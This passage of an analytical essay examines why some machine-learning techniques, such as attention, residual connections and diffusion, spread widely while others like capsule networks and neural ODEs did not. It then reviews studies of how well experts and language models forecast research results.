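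Expectations for capsules were high. Hinton told the *New York Times* that "History is going to repeat itself," then added "I think" (University of Toronto, *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve*, 2017). The paper was more cautious, comparing capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition in the early 2000s and predicting that capsules would need "a lot more small insights" to beat the established method.

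Capsule networks' performance on the CIFAR-10 photographs should have worried readers at the time. An ensemble of seven had an error of 10.6 percent, while a single residual network had reached 6.43 percent two years earlier. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the varied backgrounds, which capsules try to account for along with the object. Most useful photographs also have such backgrounds.

Researchers later tried capsules on lung X-rays, faulty machinery, forged videos and other problems, often with good results on small datasets (*Learning with Capsules*, 2022). But capsules did not become the usual choice. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule design reached only 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet, when the leading transformers and convolutional networks were at about 90 percent.

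One explanation is that capsules were poorly suited to the available hardware. *Learning with Capsules* cites a test in which a capsule model needed about a quarter of the FLOP and a sixteenth of the parameters of a convolutional network, yet ran much more slowly because standard software and chips handled its operations poorly.

The other explanation is that the central mechanism did not work as intended. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 versions and found no sign that capsules formed a hierarchy of parts and wholes. Routing in the middle layers hardly changed from one image to another, and many capsules became inactive because their gradients vanished. In one five-layer design, only about six of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer remained active. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) found that the routing could even harm robustness,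 and that simple convolutional networks did better on distorted and overlapping digits. These findings support the second explanation more than the first because they come from small images, where slow hardware was much less of an obstacle.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

A residual network changes its numbers in a series of jumps, h + f(h). Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, asked what happens as the jumps become smaller and more numerous. In the limit, the network describes continuous change:

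dh/dt = f(h, t)

A standard program called a solver then computes the final value and sets the number of steps. If h starts at 1 and f(h) is −h, one full step gives 0, two half steps give 0.25, and four quarter steps give 0.32. The exact answer at time 1 is 0.37.

Ordinary training stores the output of every layer. Chen and colleagues instead recomputed those values by running the equation backwards, so extra depth needed no extra memory. Users could also trade accuracy for speed after training. The model could handle measurements taken at irregular times, such as those in a patient's medical records, which are awkward for recurrent networks.

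"Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2018. In Synced's *NeurIPS 2018 Best Paper Team* (2018), David Duvenaud, who led the team, called it "just a proof of concept" with mostly toy experiments. He said the models needed more computation than ordinary ones at the time, although he had hoped they would need less. He also thought reviewers liked mathematics in a paper "because math is forever", which is a reason not to treat the award as a prediction of practical use.

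The main image test used handwritten digits, where the new network had an error of 0.42 percent and a small residual network 0.41 percent. The number of solver steps grew during training, so the model became slower as it learned. Two years later, *How to train your neural ODE* (2020) still said that long training times could make the method impractical. The original paper had also overstated the efficiency of the backward calculation. It reported that this calculation needed about half as many steps as the forward one, but a correction now gives a ratio of about 0.8, after other researchers in 2026 traced the error to a logging bug.

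Neural differential equations remained useful mainly for irregular data and scientific modelling, and did not replace residual networks. The 2018 paper also described a way to generate data by continuously transforming random noise, and this method became more influential. In 2022 researchers introduced flow matching, which trains such models without running a differential equation solver, and Stable Diffusion 3 uses a version of it. A reviewer who dismissed the technique in 2020 because training took too much compute would have missed this later use.

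### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in June 2014. A generator turns random numbers into fake data, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an example is real. The generator trains to raise that estimate for its fakes, while the discriminator trains to tell them apart. The best possible discriminator gives

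D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

If a picture is three times as common among real examples as among fakes, D is 0.75, so the generator does better by producing it more often. When the two distributions match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the generator can't improve further.

The first pictures from adversarial networks were small and blurry, and Goodfellow's team did not claim they were better than those from existing methods. The team also warned that the generator might produce the same few outputs over and over. Even so, in 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called adversarial training the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years. By the end of 2018, adversarial networks were producing convincing portraits of people who did not exist, and researchers were also using them to sharpen photographs and synthesise speech.

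Generative adversarial networks (GANs) never worked well for text. The generator learns from how the discriminator's estimate changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts. Training also remained unstable, because each network's task changes whenever the other improves. Diffusion models avoid this problem by training a single network on a fixed task, predicting noise, and from 2021 they produced better images.

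Adversarial networks still have one clear advantage, which is that they generate a picture in a single pass. Developers also use adversarial training in diffusion models, the successor to adversarial networks. They use it to make some of these models generate a picture in a few steps, and to train the network that compresses pictures for Stable Diffusion.

Adversarial networks were the standard way to generate images in 2019 but no longer were by 2023, so a forecast of breadth needs a date. Awards and citation counts are poor measures of current breadth because they record past influence. Three years after diffusion models had overtaken adversarial networks, NeurIPS gave the 2014 paper that introduced them a Test of Time award and noted its more than 85,000 citations (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, 2024).

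### How many improvements survive a retest

Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the about 40 changes tested in 2021, or one in eight. In their own study, two of 19 changes remained improvements after correction, and one did after the larger training runs. Counting all six changes that looked better before correction would raise that study's share to almost one in three. About one in ten is a reasonable but rough estimate.

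The base rate of general capability multipliers should be much lower than the success rates in these studies. Both studies tested changes that had already attracted some attention, and the average published technique is probably less promising. The changes also only had to improve language models, whereas a multiplier becomes standard in several kinds of task. Softpick's gain of 0.9 points on English benchmarks is far less than what residual connections achieved.

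Retests can also miss multipliers, especially those whose gains appear only in much larger networks. But neither Softpick nor HybridNorm has become a multiplier. Multipliers would outnumber survivors in the 2026 study only if at least three of the 17 rejected changes were multipliers, and nothing in the results so far suggests that.

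## What the cases share and where they differ

The techniques that spread share several obvious features, such as working on almost any kind of data, but techniques that never spread often have the same features. A better way to tell the two groups apart may be to see how a technique's advantage changes as networks grow, but few of the original papers measured this.

### The six cases side by side

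Attention has two rows in the table because the 2014 translation paper and the 2017 transformer paper received different grades. Nobody records when a method becomes standard, so the years column gives the time from the first paper to a strong result in another field.

| Technique | First task | Did the authors predict breadth? | Similar work by others | Years to a second field | What had to change first | Grade |
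|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2014 | Translation | No | Two groups within two months | 0.5 (image captions) | Nothing, for sequence tasks | Inferable for sequences, latent as a core operation |
| Transformer, 2017 | Translation | Yes, for images, audio and video | Two other designs without recurrence | 3.3 (image recognition) | Larger image collections | Stated, but size latent |
| Residual connections, 2015 | Image recognition | Yes, for "non-vision problems" | Highway networks, seven months earlier | 0.8 (translation) | Nothing | Stated for vision, inferable elsewhere |
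| Batch normalization, 2015 | Image recognition | Yes, but for recurrent networks, which it suited badly | None close | 2.3 (translation, as layer normalization) | Averaging within one example | Inferable for networks without recurrence |
| Diffusion, 2015 | Small images | Yes, for any data | One group, four years later | 6 (audio) | A simpler loss and better networks | Stated, but practical value latent |
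| Human preferences, 2017 | Simulated robots and games | Vaguely | Earlier work on simpler problems | 3.2 (summaries) | Fluent language models | Inferable for text, latent for chatbots |
| Checkable answers (GRPO), 2024 | Mathematics | No | Others used PPO for the same purpose | 0.9 (programming and science) | Stronger base models | Inferable, but size latent |

The authors' predictions were a poor guide to how quickly a technique would spread. Attention and GRPO reached a second field within a year, although their authors had made no predictions, while diffusion took longest, although its authors had made the boldest claim.

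It mattered more whether anything else had to change first. Attention and residual connections were ready to use in other areas, and both spread there in under a year. The other five first needed more data, better models or a revised version of the method. GRPO's delay was short because several companies were already building the base models it needed. This pattern is loose, with only seven cases, but it suggests that a reviewer should ask what a technique still lacks and who is working on it.

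### Seven warning signs

To test possible warning signs, we need promising techniques that did not spread, such as capsule networks, neural differential equations and highway networks. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) includes three more in its comparison of ten network designs. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. The Performer approximates attention so that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with simple layers that mix information between positions. Adversarial networks were the standard way to generate images for several years, so they don't belong in this group.

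| Sign at publication | Techniques that spread (of 7) | Techniques that did not (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Works on any vectors or sequences | 7 | 5 |
| Makes few assumptions about the task | 6 | 5 |
| Easy to add to existing systems | 5 | 3 |
| Removes a known bottleneck | 6 | 5 |
| Suits parallel hardware | 4 | 4 |
| First paper includes a second kind of task | 4 | 3 |
| Several groups found it at about the same time | 2 | 3 |

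These counts involve judgement. For example, GRPO fails on assumptions because it needs a task with a score, and the 2014 attention system fails on hardware because it still used a recurrent network.

None of the signs separates the techniques that spread from those that didn't. The techniques that spread had an average of 4.9 of the seven signs, and the others had 4.7. The Performer had all seven and did not spread, while residual connections spread with all seven and diffusion spread with only three.

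The groups differ most in how easily people could add the technique to existing systems, but reclassifying one technique in each group would reverse this difference. Ease of addition is an even weaker predictor in a larger sample. Nearly all of the 40 changes in the 2021 retest were easy to add to a transformer, but most brought no clear gain.

Simultaneous discovery was, if anything, more common among the failures. MLP-Mixer appeared in May 2021, and within days researchers at Facebook and Oxford published nearly the same design. An idea that several groups have at once is probably a natural next step, but it may still be a poor one.

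The sign about bottlenecks is more useful if we also ask what the technique gives up. Residual connections made deep networks trainable, and accuracy rose. The Performer processed long texts with less compute, but its predictions were worse. When Tay and colleagues enlarged it from about 220 to 740 million parameters, its loss fell by only 2.7 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for an ordinary transformer.

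### Results at several sizes

Tay and colleagues trained more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table shows SuperGLUE scores for four of the designs. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated design search, and the gated version uses GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU. The sizes listed are for the ordinary transformer, and those of the other designs differ somewhat.

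| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| 223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| 738 million | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 52.4 |
| 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 | not given |

The Evolved Transformer beat the ordinary one at the two smallest sizes but fell behind at larger ones, so a reviewer who tested only those two sizes would have expected it to replace the ordinary one. The gated transformer beat the ordinary one at every size except 738 million parameters, where it trailed by four points even though its loss was lower. A reviewer who tested only that size would have rejected one of the few changes that later became standard. Testing at several sizes is therefore much more informative than testing at one, even a large one.

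The ordinary transformer improved more steadily with size than the other nine designs. But by 2022, researchers had spent five years learning how to train it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that well-known methods attract more follow-up research and tuning, which improve their results further. The transformer may therefore scale well partly because it was already successful.

### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

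Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications they require. Deep networks became successful only after researchers began to train them on graphics processors, which were designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

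*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) attributes success to generality and scale. Researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress slows, and a more general method overtakes the program as computation gets cheaper. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those built around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used detailed knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

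Sutton's and Hooker's accounts differ on why capsule networks failed. Sutton's argument suggests that they failed because their designers built in a theory of how parts make up objects. Hooker cites a report that capsules run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips used for most AI. The central mechanism itself worked badly in the tests on small images, which favours Sutton's explanation.

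Neural differential equations fit Hooker's argument better than Sutton's. They assume little about the task, so Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect them to lose, but they need many calculations one after another, which parallel chips can't speed up much. The Vision Transformer supports Sutton, because convolutional networks' built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together stopped helping once there was enough training data.

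MLP-Mixer has very little built-in knowledge and consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which chips handle best, yet Tay and colleagues found it difficult to scale. Generality and suitable hardware may be necessary for wide success, but they are not sufficient. Hooker makes a similar point by comparing breakthroughs to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, because many things have to go right and a single weakness can prevent success. This would explain why a technique like the Performer can show every promising sign and still fail.

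Both essays were also written with hindsight. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and Sutton gives no failed general methods for comparison. A reviewer can apply Hooker's account more easily on the day of publication, because anyone can measure how fast a method runs on current chips. To apply Sutton's, the reviewer has to test the method with increasing amounts of computation.

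### How much computation each technique saved

Gundlach and colleagues ran such tests for language models. They first did ablations, training a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replacing one modern component at a time with an older one.

Most components saved less than a factor of 2. Normalizing the input to each block instead of the output saved a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) saved 1.67. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of marking word order, saved 1.44, and SwiGLU saved 1.17. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

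These gains did not multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM with a transformer, gives a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. For four changes made to the transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Removing one component from a finished system can therefore exaggerate its contribution.

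They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each set of results with a curve:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, A is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α, which describes how quickly the loss falls, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the two losses are set equal, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. Ten times as much computation makes the gain about 1.9 times as large. This is why the gain rose from 7.9 to 29 when the researchers chose a harder target. A transformer with mostly 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements added a nearly constant factor.

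The other scale-dependent change was a rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computation to enlarge the network. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase network size and training text in about equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in the range OpenAI had tested, but the difference grows beyond it.

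Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule 3.7, which together make about 1,300. All the changes they included gave a factor of 3,360, so the rest contributed only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total (log 1,300 / log 3,360).

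The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. The largest transformer run used roughly 2×10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The total is also very sensitive to the fitted exponents. In the least favourable check, changing the difference between them by 25 percent gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The researchers note that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But their training sequences had only 128 tokens, which probably helped the LSTM because it had less to remember.

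The 88 percent may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate gains of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but both studies found that the gain grows with computation.

### Two other estimates

Ho and colleagues estimated progress from published results instead of new experiments. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. They warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain that large.

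Their estimate for the transformer is a factor of 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7, far below 352. Much of the disagreement arises because they model the transformer as reducing loss by a fixed percentage, so its estimated gain barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. If the advantage grows with scale, a single number for all sizes won't show most of it.

Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured may come from better training text rather than new techniques, because their method cannot separate the two. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better text gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. The article argues that work on models mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, an effect that a small experiment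 can't show. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most of the measured gains.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50, based on the original translation results. The lower figure comes from comparing one small transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks. Against single models, the same results imply gains of about 3 to 6, so 20 is not a safe lower limit.

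Their own experiments are more useful. They classed some techniques as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale, and others as compute-dependent, meaning most of the benefit appears at large scale. They then tested examples of both in two small language models. In sparse attention, each word draws on only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values between heads.

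| Technique | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Both compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. They may have slightly beaten the baseline in the larger model, since both reached a lower loss, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's own definition. The supposedly compute-independent techniques lost much of their advantage at the larger size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the size of the model tested affects the verdict.

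### What a small test would miss

The transformer, the largest multiplier in these experiments, looked far less important at small scale than it later became, with a gain of 7.9 rather than several hundred. A small test could still have caught it, because 7.9 was already larger than the gain from any single component Gundlach and colleagues removed. A reviewer who flagged every gain above a factor of 2 would have caught the transformer but badly underestimated its importance. The same reviewer would have missed the Chinchilla rule, which made little difference at small scale, and rejected sparse attention as harmful.

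Small tests can also make a technique look too good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that many published gains came from poorly tuned baselines. Even the best alternatives gave a smaller speedup as models grew, falling to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a newer optimizer that kept a speedup of 20 to 30 percent at that size, and its lead grew with longer training. Reviewers therefore can't apply the same correction for model size to every technique.

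Small tests are a reasonable way to find ordinary improvements. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations used in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. For a technique whose gain grows with scale, however, the reviewer needs results at several sizes, and the trend may still be unclear until someone does a large run.

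A general capability multiplier becomes easier to recognise as budgets grow. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at 2026 budgets, but by then every large developer would notice the advantage too.

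## How well experts and language models predict research results

A reviewer who can't test a new technique on models of several sizes has to judge it from the paper. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such judgements on three different questions: which of two methods will score higher on a test, which of two papers will be cited more, and whether a particular advance will happen by a particular date.

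Someone could answer all three questions correctly and still not foresee a multiplier. In 2014, the right answers for attention were that the new translation system would score below Moses on the full test, that its paper would be cited far more than most, and that neural networks would overtake phrase-based translation within about two years. Someone who knew all this would still have had no idea that attention would help predict protein shapes.

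### Reviewers' scores and later citations

In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS, had two independent committees review the same tenth of the submissions. Seven years later, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) measured the correlation between the reviewers' scores and the papers' citations. Correlation is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line.

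Among accepted papers, quality scores had effectively no correlation with citations (0.05). Reviewers' scores for likely impact had only a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the highest of the three, at 0.25, perhaps because clear papers are easier both to judge and to build on. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

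Accepted papers have all passed the same bar, so their scores cover a narrow range, which weakens any correlation. Among rejected papers, the correlation between quality and citations was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones, and a safety reviewer looking for multipliers needs to identify the good ones.

They also estimated that half the variation in quality scores came from reviewers' personal judgement. In a simple model, averaging three reviewers' scores would reduce that share to a quarter and lower a correlation with citations by only about 13 percent. The correlation would fall further among accepted papers, because the real differences between them are smaller, but disagreement among reviewers probably isn't the whole explanation.

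The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the two committees disagreed on 23 percent of papers, and about half the accepted list would change if the conference ran the process again. These figures are compatible because if each committee accepts 23 papers in 100 and they disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, which is about half its list.

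### Choosing the better of two methods

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods that a single paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Each pair had been tested on at least three benchmarks, and the task was to predict which method had done better on most of them.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing served on five panels, each covering a topic its members knew. The panels judged 45 pairs in all, and each member spent about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent. Choosing the best expert in each topic after seeing the answers would have raised accuracy only to 60 percent.

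The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Individual votes matched the panel's majority 75.1 percent of the time, but five people voting by coin toss would match their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts toward that majority.

Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4 percent. On a test this small, someone guessing would do at least as well about 4 percent of the time. The model scored 77 percent on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is much better evidence that it had learned something. But the experts did not take the full test, and the 45 pairs were a harder selection, so we can't compare the 77 percent with the experts' 48.9 percent.

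Without this training, leading models scored only about 50 percent, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. But they asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if the model chose the right method both times. Independent random guesses would earn 25 percent under this rule, so untrained GPT-4.1's score of 51.9 percent may reflect some real skill.

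Several checks suggest that the trained model did not rely on superficial clues. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method made little difference to its predictions. Unlike the model, the experts often fell for mathematically complicated methods that didn't work, which fits David Duvenaud's suspicion that reviewers like mathematics. The model also scored 63.6 percent on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, whose results it could not have read.

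*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) got similar results with a much smaller model. The study used 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, chose the better method 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training. A version that explained its choices scored 71.4 percent.

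The pairs of methods in this study were fairly easy to judge. Mule and colleagues left out pairs whose scores differed by less than about 0.8 standard deviations of the leaderboard's results. Their main training and test sets also covered the same years, so the model mostly compared methods from a period covered by its training data, which requires less foresight than judging methods from the following year.

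### Predicting citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers would have more citations, given their titles, abstracts and publication dates. They used GRPO on 720,341 pairs of papers from similar fields and periods, rewarding correct choices. They tested their best model on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period this training covered, and required the same answer whichever paper came first. The model was right 83.1 percent of the time, up from 71.7 percent before the training.

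The model's original training data might have included information about some of the test papers, because its developers released the underlying version in July 2025. Tong and colleagues therefore looked separately at papers from September to December. The trained model scored 81.4 percent on these, compared with 69.6 percent for the untrained one, so earlier exposure to the papers explains little of the result. Training also helped when both papers came from the same professor, subject and quarter, so the model had learned more than how to recognise famous names.

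The choice of pairs explains more. In computer science and physics, the more cited paper needed at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. A pair with 40 and 8 citations qualifies, but a pair with 400 and 250 does not. The second pair is harder to judge and closer to the choice a reviewer faces when several papers look important.

Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after the papers appeared. Few researchers noticed the 2015 diffusion paper for five years, so a judge trained on such early citations could have ranked it below a more fashionable paper. That ranking would have been correct by early citations, but the judge would have failed to identify a technique that became a multiplier.

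One of their examples does involve something like generality. The judge correctly predicted that a paper on Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, would be cited more than one on generating training questions. Its written reasoning was that optimisation algorithms stay useful while methods of producing training data change quickly. This is a sensible argument, but nobody checked whether the judge could pick out the algorithms that spread, as opposed to the papers that were cited more.

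#### Papers that reviewers rejected

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for important papers that conferences had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,861 AI papers and their reviews, then rewarded it for giving high ratings to papers that were later highly cited. Their main test used the 1,000 most-cited papers out of 2,365 that reviewers had rejected and other venues later published.

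On these papers, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers' ratings. It rated 10.2 percent of them at least 7 out of 10, while human reviewers rated 1.8 percent that highly, so the model still missed about nine in ten of the papers it was meant to identify.

"High-impact" is also a generous label for this group, since its bottom tenth averaged fewer than six citations, compared with 214 for the top tenth. The model also rated papers almost a point higher than people did on average, so it would have flagged more of them even if it were no better at telling high-impact papers from the rest. Rasool and colleagues emphasise how many cited papers the model flags, but an editor would also need to know how many low-impact ones it flags.

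The human correlation of 0.492 is also puzzling. When Rasool and colleagues divided the papers into tenths by citations, the average human rating stayed between 4.69 and 5.32, with no steady trend. These ten averages have a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with citations, although averages usually correlate more strongly than individual papers do. For the most-cited accepted papers, the study reports a correlation of 0.18 for humans and 0.427 for the model. The 0.18 is closer to what Cortes and Lawrence found.

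#### Surprising language

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, didn't train a model to make forecasts. They measured how surprising a paper's abstract was to existing language models, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens in the abstract, and p_i is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

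They applied this to more than 2 million papers published after the models' training data ended. Surprising papers in the natural and social sciences appeared more often in either the most or the least prestigious journals. These papers collected fewer citations at first, but from more disciplines. The wider range of disciplines is relevant to breadth, although use by another academic discipline is different from use on another kind of AI task.

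However, surprise, measured as a language model's perplexity, is a poor way to tell good papers from bad ones. One model's average perplexity was 9.15 for ordinary research articles, 12.19 for papers that *Chemical & Engineering News* picked as highlights of 2024, and 12.09 for retracted articles.

Zhang and Evans also warn that their measure may miss advances in methods, and multipliers are advances of this kind. An abstract can use ordinary words to describe a technique such as adding a block's input to its output.

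### Whether and when an advance will happen

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can forecast specific advances. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Depending on the question, the model must predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of four approaches will achieve it, or when it will happen.

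The table shows results for events that happened after each model's training data ended. Random guessing would score 50 percent on the yes-or-no questions and 25 percent on the choice of approach.

| Model | Will it happen? (%) | Which approach? (%) | Median error in date (months late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1 | 79.2 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6 | 69.9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0 | 58.9 | 10 |
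| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 53.0 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6 | 46.6 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3 | 43.4 | 4 |

The models were good at recognising plausible approaches but had almost no success predicting whether an advance would happen. Wu and colleagues point out that always answering "no" would have been right 57 percent of the time. This comparison is a little harsh, because they corrected the models' scores for any bias towards yes or no, and the same correction would probably bring a constant "no" down to 50 percent.

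The questions whose answer was "no" described altered versions of real findings. One real finding, from December 2025, was that certain drugs strengthen pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. In the altered version, the drugs did not strengthen pain relief. GPT-5.4 got both wrong. It rejected the real finding on the grounds that such a narrow result was unlikely to appear by that date, which is a reasonable assumption for most narrow results that someone might propose.

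GPT-5.4 scored about 50 percent even on events from before its training data ended, which that data might have covered. The low scores must therefore partly reflect poor recall or the difficulty of telling a real finding from a slightly altered one, and not only a lack of foresight.

The predicted dates are also late partly because a study can check only advances that have already arrived. Suppose several advances are equally likely to arrive in 2025, 2027 or 2029, and a sensible forecaster answers 2027 for each. A study in early 2026 can include only those that arrived in 2025, so every forecast it checks will be two years late. Questions written before anyone knows the answer avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues give one example, an April 2026 question about when an AI system would reach 83 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. A model did so the next month, earlier than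 any of the tested models had predicted. This supports the claim that models expect slower progress than actually occurs, but it is only one question.

People correctly answered 73 percent of yes-or-no questions about a sample of 100 AI events, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o, which was given the same evidence. GPT-4o was the weakest of the six models at dates and is now an old system. Many of the events had also already happened when the participants answered. They were told to skip any they recognised, but a half-remembered headline could still have helped them. The result shows that the questions weren't impossible to answer, but it doesn't establish that experts can forecast advances well.

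### Why ranking papers is easier than forecasting events

One language model can pick the more-cited paper 83 percent of the time, while others can't tell whether an advance will happen, partly because a comparison requires less knowledge. Suppose technique A has a 4 percent chance of becoming standard in several fields and technique B has a 1 percent chance. To rank them, a forecaster only has to see that A is more likely to succeed, but estimating A's chance also requires knowing how often similar techniques succeed, how quickly people adopt them and what rivals will appear.

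A forecaster comparing two papers also has the advantage of knowing that both already exist and that one of them must win. CUSP's multiple-choice questions likewise list four approaches, one of which works, and GPT-5.4 chose the right one 79 percent of the time. When it had to propose an approach without seeing options, its plans scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what scientists did.

The other difference is that Tong and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of examples with known outcomes, while Wu and colleagues tested general-purpose models without further training. Training raised GPT-4.1's score from about 52 to 77 percent in the comparison of methods, so it might improve yes-or-no forecasts too.

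The question "Will this technique become standard in three kinds of task by 2030?" is similar to those in CUSP. Language models would probably be more reliable at judging which of two techniques is more likely to spread, although how much these rankings could improve a screen depends on the base rate.

Forecasts also have to be specific, because a vague one, such as that a technique "will influence many areas", can easily come true. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on a topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over the next few months. With one way of summarising the papers, GPT-4.1 had at least one successful idea in 76 percent of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did in 95 percent. But Qwen's ideas were broader, which made them easier to match with some later paper,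 and Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of its lead came from this.

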